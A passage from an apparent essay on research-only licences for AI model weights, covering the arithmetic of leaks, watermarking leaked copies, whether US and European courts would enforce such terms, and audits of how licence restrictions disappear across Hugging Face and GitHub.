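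The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, what safeguards it had used to keep them from sharing the weights, and what takedown notices it had sent. They also asked whether it had considered giving access through an API or a restricted environment on its own machines, and gave it nine days to answer. The number of approved researchers matters because the chance of a leak depends on it. Experts told VentureBeat that the senators' letter threatened open-source AI. Zuckerberg declined to comment to the outlet but reaffirmed a commitment to open science.

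Later that month, VentureBeat covered reports that Meta planned to make LLaMA available commercially. On 18 July, Meta released Llama 2 for research and business use. In its announcement, Meta (2023) cited more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA but did not say how many it had granted. It also argued that wide release was safer because many outsiders could test the model and find problems quickly.

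The announcement doesn't mention the leak, so the leak may have had little to do with the change. But it had weakened the case for keeping companies out, since by then the restriction mainly affected companies that respected it. Meta still required users to request access to Llama 2 on its website, but they no longer had to be researchers.

### The arithmetic of leaks

Gated access fails if a single recipient publishes the weights, so its security depends on how many people receive them. If each of n recipients leaks the weights with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

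| Chance that each recipient leaks | 10 recipients | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients | 10,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured p. With 1,000 recipients, a developer can keep the chance of a leak down to 10% only if each recipient has at most about a 1 in 9,500 chance of leaking. If the developer admits ten times as many people, its vetting has to be about ten times as good to keep the risk the same. Meta would have had 1,000 recipients if it had approved 1% of the 100,000 people who eventually applied for LLaMA.

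Independence is a doubtful assumption, because recipients' behaviour has common causes. For example, all of them are more likely to leak a model that outsiders badly want. Suppose a developer doesn't know how much outsiders want its model, and thinks p, each recipient's chance of leaking it, is equally likely to be 0.01% or 0.19%. The average is still 0.1%, but for 1,000 recipients the overall chance of a leak is about 47%, not 63%. This kind of uncertainty makes the simple formula overestimate the risk.

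The list of approved recipients can understate how many people could leak a model's weights, because one approved professor may give a whole laboratory access. The risk also accumulates over time. If 100 recipients each have a 0.1% chance of leaking the model every year, the chance of at least one leak in five years is about 39%, although by then better models may have removed the motive to leak this one.

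Even if no recipient leaks the weights, an attacker could steal them from the site that hosts them. In July 2026 an attacker using an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, which holds the files for many gated models. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several internal credentials, but no theft of gated weights. A more successful attacker could have obtained the weights of any gated model on the site without applying for access.

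It is hard to prove that restricted weights have stayed with approved recipients, since one researcher can give another a copy without leaving a public trace. Among language models, the best candidate is the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI shared with its four research partners in 2019. None of them is known to have leaked it before its general release, though by then the Brown University replica had removed much of the reason to do so. If each of the four had a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the overall chance of a leak would be only about 4%. Google DeepMind also has an application process for the weights of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules.

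### Marked copies and tracing

A developer can try to deter leaks by making them traceable. The simplest method is to send each person a different download link, as Presser believed Meta had done with LLaMA. The leaker had accidentally included the link in the torrent, so Presser thought Meta could use its records to identify the person it belonged to, though a more careful leaker would have left the link out.

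Marking the weights themselves is more robust. The developer slightly changes some of the model's numbers in a different pattern for each recipient and records the patterns. If a copy turns up in public, the developer compares it with the record to identify the recipient. The changes must be too small to affect the model's performance, so later modifications can damage them. Fine-tuning alters the same numbers, as does quantisation, which stores them less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Two recipients could also compare their copies to see where the numbers differ.

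A Mistral AI model leaked in January 2024. Someone using the name Miqu Dev posted it on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. Mensch said the files were a quantised and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had built from Llama 2 so it could start working with a few selected customers. This was a commercial arrangement, not a research licence, but the model leaked even though access was limited to a few customers, who may have had many employees between them.

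Mensch didn't say whether the watermark had identified the employee. On the page where the model appeared, he only suggested that the poster "might consider attribution" and did not demand the model's removal. In the thread *Might consider attribution*, users wondered whether quantisation had defeated the watermark, and one replied that Mistral itself had supplied the quantised version. One user wrote that people had already converted the files back to a more precise format several times, and another that the converted weights could be trained further. Even if Mistral knew who was responsible, it could not have recovered those copies.

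Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises a site that shares open models through links that "can never be taken down". The site is presented as a home for open models, but the same method would work for leaked ones. A developer who traces a leak to a recipient can refuse them future models and perhaps sue, but that does not stop strangers from sharing the file.

Marking each recipient's copy of the weights is useful mainly as a deterrent, because recipients who expect to be caught have a reason to be careful. If marking cut the chance of a leak by each of 1,000 recipients from 0.1% to 0.01%, the chance of at least one leak would fall from 63% to about 10%. But it would do little to deter someone who steals a recipient's password, since the mark would identify the recipient, not the thief.

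## Whether the terms can be enforced in court

A developer who knows who broke a research-only licence still needs a legal claim against them. Copyright would be the strongest claim because it binds everyone who copies a protected work, while a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Laws on takedowns, hacking and trade secrets apply in narrower circumstances. Most of the relevant cases are American, and no court appears to have ruled yet on a research-only licence for model weights.

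Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, examined each of these claims in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). They found that, as of December 2024, no developer had gone to court for damages or an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something) over its terms of use. Some had suspended users' accounts, and Meta had sent takedown notices over LLaMA. Developers had had opportunities to sue. Licences for image generators such as Stable Diffusion almost always prohibit sexual images of real people made without their consent, and many people have used the models to make them. San Francisco's city attorney, not a model developer, sued website owners over such images in August 2024.

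Henderson and Lemley think developers have held back from enforcing their terms mainly because their legal case is weak. No developer is publicly known to have sued over a weights licence since their paper appeared.

### Copyright in the weights

A copyright licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be infringement. If someone copies a work in ways the permission doesn't cover, the owner can sue for infringement. But if nobody owns copyright in a model's weights, users don't need permission to copy them, and breaking the licence can't be infringement.

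American copyright protects only what a human has authored. In guidance from 2023, the US Copyright Office compared a chatbot prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. Someone can ask for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, but the machine determines the rhymes and the words. Henderson and Lemley argue that training a model is similar. Developers choose the data and the method, but an automated process sets the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. Developers can push a model towards a political viewpoint by training it on selected texts, but they still don't write the weights themselves.

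Weights may also be too functional for copyright to protect. American copyright excludes systems and methods of operation. In *Baker v. Selden* (1879), the Supreme Court held that copyright in a book about a bookkeeping system gave no control over the system itself. *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) applies this distinction to weights, which let a model make predictions but can't be read as expression. McCabe, formerly chief intellectual property counsel at the outsourcing company Genpact, regards the exclusion as a deliberate policy that leaves useful methods free for competitors to use.

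The best counter-argument is that courts protect compiled programs, even though hardly anyone can read their ones and zeros, and that a person who downloads a model copies the whole file. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiled program is a translation of code that a programmer wrote, whereas a model's weights do not translate a human text in this way. Their reply is persuasive for a model trained on text scraped from the web. It is a little less persuasive for a small model that staff fine-tuned on examples they wrote and selected individually, although even they did not write the weights.

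A developer could instead claim copyright in the training dataset as a collection, and argue that the model embodies it. Henderson and Lemley doubt this would work, because gathering whatever is available online takes little creativity and a model rarely resembles its dataset closely enough to count as an adaptation. A developer could also argue that the model has memorised texts the developer owns, but that would concede a point that authors and publishers are trying to prove in their lawsuits against AI companies. Copyright probably does protect the inference code released with a model, but users can run the weights with other software.

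Defenders of research-only licences can cite *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), in which a federal appeals court held that the terms of an open-source software licence were enforceable copyright conditions. The decision shows that a licence can bind people who paid nothing for the work. But that software was protected by copyright because people had written it, and model weights may not have the same protection.

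Even if copyright protected the weights, breaking some research-only terms might not infringe it. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about a computer game's terms, the court required a link between the broken term and one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. A ban on giving copies to companies clearly has that link, but a ban on selling text the model produced may not, in which case the developer could enforce that ban only as a contract term.

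### Who has agreed to the contract

American courts readily enforce online agreements. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) studied 86 generative AI tools, all of which had terms. It cites an earlier survey by Lemley in which every court to consider the question had upheld agreements that users accept by clicking. Few users read such terms, but this rarely prevents enforcement. A researcher who clicks "accept" to download a gated model has very probably made a contract, and many courts would find one even without a click if the notice of the terms was conspicuous.

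The developer's position is much worse once copies appear elsewhere. People often re-upload models with the licence altered or missing, and Henderson and Lemley found a version of Stable Diffusion that anyone could use through a page showing no terms. Someone who gets a model that way has not agreed to any terms. If the weights come with a licence file stating that use amounts to acceptance, a court would have to decide whether the user had reasonable notice of it. Such a file is weaker evidence of agreement than a click, because users don't have to open it.

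Mistral tries to deal with this in its Research License by granting rights directly to each recipient. But if the weights aren't protected by copyright, recipients don't need those rights and have no reason to accept conditions in return. Courts have sometimes enforced terms attached to a particular object or piece of software against later owners. According to Henderson and Lemley, however, courts dislike restrictions imposed by someone who doesn't own the thing restricted.

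The developer could still sue whoever passed on the file, unless the licence allowed sharing. OPT's and MiniMax's licences allow it if the notices stay attached. Even if sharing the file breached the licence, the person responsible may be a student who could never pay for the consequences.

Vague terms are also harder to enforce, even when both sides clearly agreed to them. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025), prompted by a lawsuit over a data licence, recommends listing specific uses such as fine-tuning instead of relying on general terms. American courts often read an unclear standard contract against the party that wrote it, which could hurt Meta in a dispute over OPT's undefined terms.

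Open-source lawyers have also tried suing for breach of contract alone. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity, sued the television maker Vizio under the GPL, a licence that requires companies distributing a program to provide its source code. Meeker (2024), in *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues*, explains that the Conservancy was not the software's author and asked for the code, not damages. Vizio argued that the claim was a copyright dispute and belonged in federal court, but it lost that argument, and in May 2024 the case was awaiting trial in a state court. The case offers developers some encouragement because the claim got that far without relying on copyright.

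### When copyright law overrides a contract

In the United States, copyright comes under federal law and contracts come under state law. Where the two conflict, federal law prevails, a rule known as preemption. A company could therefore admit to breaking a research-only licence and still argue that the licence is unenforceable because it gives the developer control over something Congress left free for everyone to copy.

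The Copyright Act expressly overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Most courts test for equivalence by asking whether the claim requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. They disagree about whether a promise counts as that extra element.

The closest precedent for a research-only licence favours developers. ProCD sold a database of telephone listings, and the terms of its consumer version banned commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and put the listings online for profit. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the terms, reasoning that a contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, which binds everyone. Henderson and Lemley accept that courts following this decision would almost certainly reject an argument that the Copyright Act expressly overrides a non-commercial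 restriction on model weights.

The federal appeals court in New York took a different approach in *Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, and it accused Google of copying the transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius couldn't sue for infringement because it didn't own the lyrics. The court held that copyright law preempted the contract claim because Genius was trying to control copying. A developer suing over uncopyrightable weights would be in much the same position. Conceding that the weights have no copyright wouldn't avoid preemption, which covers material that copyright deliberately leaves unprotected.

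California's federal courts have issued conflicting decisions. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (Northern District of California, May 2024), Judge William Alsup dismissed a suit by X Corp., the owner of the social network X, against Bright Data, which collects public posts and sells them. Alsup asked whether enforcing X's terms would obstruct the purposes of copyright law, a broader test than looking for an extra element, and decided that it would. X's users owned their posts, so X had no right to exclude others from them. Its terms would also have removed fair use, which permits some copying without permission, and restricted the use of facts that nobody owns.

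Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024) called the decision in X Corp. v. Bright Data arguably a significant departure from years of case law. Guy Rub, a law professor, welcomed it in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, and noted that Judge Alsup's test avoided many earlier rulings in the same region that had rejected preemption of contract claims.

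Alsup distinguished the standard terms that X imposed on hundreds of millions of people from contracts that sophisticated parties negotiate. On this reasoning, a court would probably be more likely to enforce OpenAI's non-commercial agreement for its GPT-2 partners than a licence that anyone can accept with a click.

In March 2026 another judge in the same district, Trina Thompson, ruled more favourably for companies that rely on their terms. Reddit had accused Anthropic of scraping its users' posts to train Claude. According to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026), Thompson held that Reddit's ban on scraping for commercial use created obligations beyond copyright, so copyright law did not preempt the claim. The case went back to a California state court, where Reddit still has to prove its claim.

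The ruling gives developers only limited help. Thompson applied the extra-element test, so the decision doesn't settle Alsup's broader objection, and neither judge's ruling binds the other. Reddit could also cite its users' privacy, and it alleged that Anthropic had bypassed technical safeguards. A developer has no comparable grievance when a company runs a downloaded file on its own computers.

Henderson and Lemley discuss non-commercial terms separately from other restrictions because such terms can work like a price. Scientists use the model for free, and everyone else pays. Courts usually enforce promises to pay, even where they would strike down a bare ban on copying. The analogy suits MiniMax and Mistral, which sell permission for commercial use, better than Meta, which considered OPT-175B premature for any commercial deployment. But under Alsup's approach, seeking payment for something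 a company doesn't own counts against the company. Henderson and Lemley add that a developer who wants payment could ask for it directly, whereas a non-commercial licence can exclude competitors no matter how much they offer to pay.

Courts are probably least likely to enforce bans on using a model to build a rival, since these restrict competition as well as copying. They are more likely to enforce bans on harmful uses, such as a rule against impersonating real people, which protects those people's privacy and has little to do with copying.

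McCabe proposes a middle course between routine enforcement and routine refusal, in which courts would look harder at contracts that give one company exclusive control over something copyright deliberately excludes. McCabe is mainly concerned with business contracts for hosted AI, in which vendors reserve for themselves whatever their systems learn from customers. A weights licence is arguably a simpler case, because the developer gives away the valuable part, the weights, and uses the contract only to limit what people do with them.

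### Takedowns, hacking and trade secrets

The takedown procedure in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) also depends on copyright. Even a notice based on a doubtful claim can work, because hosting companies usually remove files without waiting for a court. Meta's notices over LLaMA removed some copies, but Henderson and Lemley report that the company eventually gave up as the model spread and recipients began to contest the notices.

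The DMCA also forbids circumventing, or breaking, digital locks on copyrighted works. A password on a download page might count as a lock, but a licence condition doesn't. In December 2025 a New York judge held that an AI company does not break a lock by ignoring robots.txt, a file website owners use to ask automated programs to keep out, as Sookman explains in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*. The Copyright Office similarly said in 2024 that getting round a model's safety guardrails was not circumvention.

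The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, is less useful to developers than it once seemed. Some courts had applied it to anyone who used a website in ways its owner had forbidden, but the Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which requires the person to enter a part of a computer that was off limits. The Act would clearly cover someone who breaks into a hosting site to steal gated weights. It does not cover a researcher who downloads a model with permission and then sells a product built on it or fine-tunes away its safeguards, because the developer has already given them the entire model.

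Trade secret law is the most plausible way to pursue someone who never agreed to a licence. It can apply to a person who acquires a secret knowing that someone else disclosed it in breach of confidence. But the owner must have made reasonable efforts to keep the secret, and most research-only licences let users pass on copies. Meta would have a better claim over LLaMA, because it screened applicants and forbade them to share the weights. That claim would have been strongest in the hours after the leak. Once a torrent had circulated for weeks, a court would probably conclude that the weights were no longer secret.

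### What a developer could recover

A developer with a valid contract still has to show that the breach harmed it. In the X case, Alsup noted that California law gives no claim for a breach without damage, as MediaPost reported in *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper*. Damage is harder to prove for a developer that gave the model away, though one that also sells commercial licences can claim the fee the user should have paid. Meta had no such price for OPT-175B, so it would have needed to prove some other loss, such as damage to its reputation from a bad product.

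Recovering money would be much easier under copyright, because American law lets a court award statutory damages for infringement without proof of loss if the owner registered the work in time. Under contract law, a developer could ask a court to order the licensee to stop selling the product or delete the weights, but Meeker describes orders to perform a contract as rare. Mistral's licence requires deletion after termination, so a court would at least have a specific obligation to enforce.

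### Europe and the United Kingdom

Mistral's licence is governed by French law and InstaDeep's by the law of England and Wales, so American decisions may not settle disputes over either. EU copyright also requires human creativity, and Henderson and Lemley cite Begoña Gonzalez Otero, who similarly doubts that it protects weights. The UK's 1988 copyright statute, by contrast, treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author. A developer could use that rule to answer the objection about human authorship, but would still have to show that a list of weights is the kind of work copyright protects.

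The EU and the UK also have a database right, which the United States lacks. It protects substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database, even if the arrangement is unoriginal. This right fits datasets much better than weights. A database consists of independent items that people can look up individually, whereas a single weight means nothing without the rest. The EU's highest court has also held that investment in creating data, as opposed to collecting it, doesn't count, and training creates the weights.

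Contract claims may be stronger in Europe, which has no direct equivalent of American preemption. *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015) concerned an airline's terms against commercial scraping of its website. The EU's highest court held that EU database law does not stop the owner of an unprotected database from restricting its use by contract, though national law still might. Under Judge Alsup's reasoning, American copyright law could block such a restriction. Mistral may therefore have a better claim against a company that accepted its licence if it sues in Paris rather than New York.

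European law can also limit what a developer can permit. In July 2026 a court in Munich held that a model hosted on German servers infringed copyright because it had memorised protected works, as Reed Smith reports in *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*. The rights at stake belonged to songwriters rather than the developer, so if other courts agree, a research licence from the developer might not be enough to make a download lawful in Germany.

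### A customer and a stranger

The table gives a developer's prospects under American law against two users of the same research-only model. The first is an American company that clicks to accept the licence, fine-tunes the model and sells the result as a customer-service assistant. The second is a stranger who downloads a leaked copy from a torrent and never sees the licence.

| Claim | The company | The stranger |
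|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| Contract | Agreed and broken; preemption depends on the court | No agreement |
| Hacking | No claim, since it had permission to download | No claim, unless the stranger broke into a computer |
| Trade secret | Weak, especially if the licence allows copies to circulate | Possible early on if the stranger knew of the leak |
| Likely recovery | The unpaid fee, perhaps an order to stop | Little or nothing |

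The case against the company depends heavily on where the developer sues. A court in Chicago would probably follow *ProCD* and reject the argument that the Copyright Act expressly overrides the contract. The company could still raise Alsup's broader objection, which the *ProCD* court didn't address. In New York the company could rely on *Genius*, and in California either side could cite a recent ruling. If the developer normally charges $200,000 a year for commercial use and the company sold its assistant for 18 months, the obvious claim is for $300,000. A long argument about preemption could cost more than that, so both sides would have good reason to settle.

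Someone who obtained the weights without agreeing to the licence would be in a stronger legal position than a company that had agreed to it, even if both sold the same product. Only copyright would clearly bind that person, and it probably doesn't cover weights. Claims such as unfair competition don't require a contract, but courts often treat them as preempted by copyright law when the complaint is really about copying.

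A hacking claim would be less far-fetched against a stranger who downloaded the files from the developer's own server through a link meant for someone else, as some people did with LLaMA. It would still be difficult if the link worked for anyone who had it, without a password.

### Obeying doubtful terms

Companies often obey terms that might fail in court. Defending a lawsuit is expensive, and a start-up's investors or customers may ask whether it has the right to use its model. Henderson and Lemley agree that terms may influence corporate users for this reason, and cite Tess Wilkinson-Ryan's finding that people feel bound by contracts even when the law wouldn't enforce them. Newman and Sawicki cite similar evidence that a term can keep deterring people after the law has made it void.

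A licence that keeps large, cautious companies from using a model for free may be enough for the developer, because those companies would probably have provided much of its income. But such a licence also deters scrupulous researchers. Llama 3.2's terms, for example, ban users from circumventing safety measures and make no exception for people studying whether those measures work.

Developers also have reasons to avoid suing. Many trained their models on other people's websites and defend this as fair use. Henderson and Lemley argue that such a company would be an unsympathetic plaintiff. If it lost, it could strengthen preemption for everyone, and if it won, website owners could use the precedent against its own scraping.

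Governments can also respond to alleged misuse, as a recent dispute over hosted models shows. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of breaching its terms by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. In July the White House accused Moonshot of improperly using another Anthropic model to create Kimi K3 and threatened sanctions, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026). Sanctions don't depend on whether a court would enforce Anthropic's terms, but few developers of research-only models could expect a government to take up their complaints.

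### Whether to rely on statutes instead

Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislatures, not developers, should decide which uses of AI are unacceptable. A statute also binds people who never agreed to a developer's terms, and the public can influence how it is made. Developers write their terms alone and have more reason to enforce those that protect their business than those that protect other people. Many of the worst uses that licences forbid, such as making sexual images of children, are already crimes.

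They also warn legislators against depending on licences. California's AI Transparency Act requires some developers to make their systems capable of marking AI-generated content. These developers must require licensees by contract to keep that capability, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed it. If the licence is unenforceable, a user who has the weights can ignore the revocation.

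Statutes have limits too, some of which Henderson and Lemley acknowledge. The American constitution prevents the government from banning much hate speech and disinformation, while a private contract might be able to forbid them. Legislators can also ban too much, and a bad statute is harder to avoid than a bad licence because users can't escape it by choosing another model. A statute also wouldn't make anonymous users easier to find.

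A statute against harmful uses would not replace a research-only licence, because the licence also forbids harmless uses. If courts refused to enforce such terms, developers who wanted to charge businesses might stop publishing their weights, as some of MiniMax's staff wanted to do with M2.7. But developers have kept publishing models under research-only terms for more than four years, even though none of them has won a case.

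## What happens to the restrictions when models are reused

A research-only licence also depends on later users knowing about it. Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes a non-commercial model and uploads the result, a student writes a program that runs it, and a company builds a product on the student's program. The hobbyist and the student each choose a licence label for their own work, and either can omit the original restriction. This loss of conditions is called licence drift.

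Since 2025, researchers have measured licence drift by comparing labels across Hugging Face and GitHub. They found that restrictive labels often disappear, especially when a program uses a model. Their figures are much weaker evidence of how often people use research-only models commercially, because the researchers counted labels, not uses.

### How the largest audit worked

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) followed licences from datasets to models and from models to programs. They collected the records of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models on Hugging Face, and traced the most popular models into 136,375 code repositories (project folders) on GitHub.

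The team linked datasets to models through the tags in which uploaders can list their training data. To link models to programs, they chose 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched GitHub for Python files that contained each model's full name. Since a name might appear only in a comment, they analysed each file's structure to separate code from comments, then looked for about 11,000 known ways of loading or running a model. This confirmed that programs used 6,999 of the models. To find each program's licence, they ran ScanCode, a tool that recognises licence texts in files.

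Jewitt and colleagues sorted the licences into ten categories, including permissive licences, three kinds of non-commercial licence, and licences written specially for AI models, such as Llama's and the RAILs. They treated each licence as a set of permissions, duties and prohibitions. Two licences conflict if one requires something the other forbids.

To apply this rule, the team started from an existing table showing which open-source licences are compatible. They added the official rules of Creative Commons, a non-profit that writes standard licences for text, images and data, and then read the AI licences. Many AI licences require any program built on the model to include the model's original terms, so a permissively licensed program that used a Llama model counted as a conflict.

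By these rules, Jewitt and colleagues found conflicts in 17.5% of links between datasets and models and 35.5% of links between models and programs. Non-commercial terms survived 20.7% of steps from dataset to model and 6.7% of steps from model to program. Permissive terms survived 82.8% and 91.9% of the same steps, respectively. "Survived" appears to mean that the licence stayed in exactly the same category. If so, a switch from one kind of non-commercial licence to another counts as a loss, even though both forbid commercial use.

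### Most of the conflicts concern other licences

Jewitt and colleagues list the ten most common kinds of conflict between models and programs, which cover all but 79 of the 128,568 cases. The table totals these cases by the model's licence and includes the remaining 79 under "all others".

| Model's licence | Conflicts | Share of conflicts | Share of all 362,424 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for AI models | 110,701 | 86.1% | 30.5% |
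| Non-commercial, all kinds | 12,646 | 9.8% | 3.5% |
| All others | 5,221 | 4.1% | 1.4% |

Non-commercial terms account for about a tenth of the conflicts. Most of the rest involve licences like Llama's, which lets most businesses use the model, so a program that omits Llama's terms has little bearing on research-only release. Only about 3% of the labelled models in the audit are non-commercial. Non-commercial terms account for a larger share of the conflicts between datasets and models, at about 36% of 13,921.

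The headline figure also depends heavily on which rules are used. Jewitt and colleagues applied two other sets of rules to the same links, one from the European Commission's Licensing Assistant, an online tool for comparing licences, and one from *PeaTMOSS* (2024), an earlier dataset that connected models to 28,575 GitHub projects.

| Link | Jewitt and colleagues' rules | European Commission's rules | PeaTMOSS rules |
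|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 17.5% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Model to program | 35.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Dataset to program | 25.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |

The European rules leave out the requirements of AI licences, such as the duty to pass on Llama's terms. Without the conflicts caused by AI licences, the share of links between models and programs that Jewitt and colleagues count as conflicts falls from 35.5% to 4.9%, close to the 3.2% found under the European rules. The two sets of rules also give much closer results for links between datasets and models, where AI licences cause few of the conflicts.

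That doesn't explain the whole gap. A rate of 3.2% is about 11,600 conflicts, fewer than the 12,646 that involve non-commercial models, so the European rules must also have let some of those through. The PeaTMOSS rate of 1.1% is about 4,000 conflicts, so its rules must have allowed, or failed to classify, at least two-thirds of the cases in which a program dropped a non-commercial label. PeaTMOSS dates from 2023, and its table probably covers fewer of the licences now in use.

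The figure of 3.5% of links is more relevant to research-only release than 35.5%, but it still includes disagreements between labels that are lawful.

### Why a permissive program may break no terms

A program that uses a Hugging Face model often just refers to it by name in a line of code and downloads the weights when someone runs it. The programmer can license their own code however they like, but an MIT licence on the program doesn't grant anyone rights to the weights.

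Developers often license a model's code and weights separately. Meta did so with the first LLaMA, and Google publishes the code for its Gemma models under the Apache licence but puts the weights under its own terms. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a paper on language models, used one model with a non-commercial research licence and several with looser terms. Its release includes code and results but no weights, with a note for users to check the terms of whichever model they choose. If such code had a permissive licence, an audit of licence labels could still record a conflict with the model's non-commercial licence.

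The table shows how four uses of a non-commercial model would look to such an audit.

| What someone does | What the audit finds | Are the non-commercial terms broken? |
|---|---|---|
| A student publishes coursework under the MIT licence; the code downloads the model | A conflict | Probably not |
| A company runs the student's code in a paid service | No further conflict, since the service is private | Yes, unless it has permission |
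| A hobbyist uploads a fine-tuned version under the Apache licence | A changed licence | Probably, since the label offers commercial rights the hobbyist lacks |
| A company builds the model into its own private software and sells it | Nothing | Yes, unless it has permission |

Audits of public code can overcount breaches because they include many experiments that nobody sells, and undercount them because most commercial software is private. In a later audit, the same research group found 167,959 GitHub programs that used Hugging Face models. About 60% had no "stars", the bookmarks that users give to projects they like, and the group excluded these as toy projects. Nothing in the 2025 study's description suggests a similar filter for programs.

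### Missing texts and missing labels

The later audit tested whether people follow much easier conditions. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined files labelled with the MIT, Apache or BSD licences in February 2026. These licences allow commercial use but require anyone who passes on a copy to keep the licence text and the copyright notice. The paper uses "permissive washing" to mean applying such a label without supplying the required documents.

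| Permissively labelled | Number checked | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Programs | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Well-known organisations did no better. Only 7 of the 462 datasets and models from the 15 most-followed verified organisations in the sample had both documents. Where a model did have both, its copyright notice reappeared in only 121 of the 2,104 links between such a model and a program (5.75%). Many of the other programs may not have broken any rule, because a program that only downloads a model when it runs doesn't pass on a copy. Developers' failure to supply the documents is harder to excuse, because it leaves people who reuse their work with no notice to preserve.

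This audit excluded every licence with non-commercial terms, so it doesn't measure how often those terms are lost. It is still relevant because the licences for OPT, Mistral's research models and MiniMax M2.7 all rely on people attaching notices to copies. If people rarely keep notices that allow commercial use, they are unlikely to be more careful about keeping notices that ban it.

In July 2026 the group widened its search to other licences in *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), which traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to a program. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. For example, 1,656 programs use all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model labelled with the Apache licence. Of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no licence and three have share-alike terms, which require anything derived from the data to keep the same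 licence.

The audit found that 37.5% of the chains with a label at every step lost at least one kind of condition. It grouped all Creative Commons bans on commercial use or modification into one category, so a switch between them did not count as a loss. Even so, fewer than 7% of those restrictions survived from dataset to program. None of the 89 models trained on wukong100m, a dataset whose terms prohibit commercial use and derivatives, kept the dataset's restrictions.

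These percentages reflect popular files more than typical licensing decisions. A dataset behind many models can appear in thousands of chains, so one missing label can greatly change the total. Whether a dataset's terms bind a model trained on it is a separate legal question.

### Families of fine-tuned models

Fine-tuned models give better evidence of licence drift than programs do. A fully fine-tuned model contains its parent model's weights in altered form, so whoever uploads it is passing on licensed material. An uploader who changes the licence label from non-commercial to MIT is offering rights they don't have, unless they own the parent model or have its owner's permission.

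Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, built family trees from the records of 1.86 million Hugging Face models. They compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that the child's licence differed from its parent's in 15% of them (about 48,000). Most of these changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. For example, Gemma's terms most often changed to Apache or MIT, and the main Creative Commons non-commercial licence often changed to MIT or to a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use.

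The other 85% of pairs kept the same licence, though many of those began with a permissive one. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) followed 60,965 chains of related models whose uploaders had declared licences. The main Creative Commons non-commercial licence stayed in place throughout 1.85% of the chains, while 0.31% switched from it to Apache, so about six chains kept the restriction for each one that made this switch.

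Developers seem to keep non-commercial labels far more often when they fine-tune a model than when they use one in a program, where only 6.7% of the labels survive. The true ratio is lower than six to one, because rarer switches, such as from non-commercial to MIT, aren't reported separately. The contrast still makes sense, because someone who uploads a fine-tuned model is licensing a version of the same thing, while a programmer is mainly thinking about the code.

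Ajibode and colleagues also report that 87 of 250 licence patterns (34.8%) contain an incompatible step. Each pattern counts once, whether it occurs in one chain or, like the all-Apache pattern, in 59% of them, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of models break their licences.

All these studies provide less evidence about licences that companies write themselves. Hugging Face offers a list of standard licences, and models under other terms, such as Mistral's Research License, generally carry the label "other". The July 2026 audit treated "other" as unknown, and Ajibode and colleagues left it out of their compatibility checks. The results for non-commercial terms therefore come mostly from Creative Commons licences. People who reuse a model may keep a company's own licence more often than a Creative Commons one if the company watches for copies, as Mistral did, or less often if nobody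 understands the label.

### Why the terms disappear

The design of Hugging Face is one cause. GitHub projects normally keep their licence in a separate file, but on Hugging Face it is usually an entry in the model card, the page that describes a model. Jewitt and colleagues found 97% of licensing information there rather than in a dedicated licence file. The uploader can choose a label without attaching the terms or leave the entry blank. About 60% of the 317,133 language models that Ajibode and colleagues studied had no licence label.

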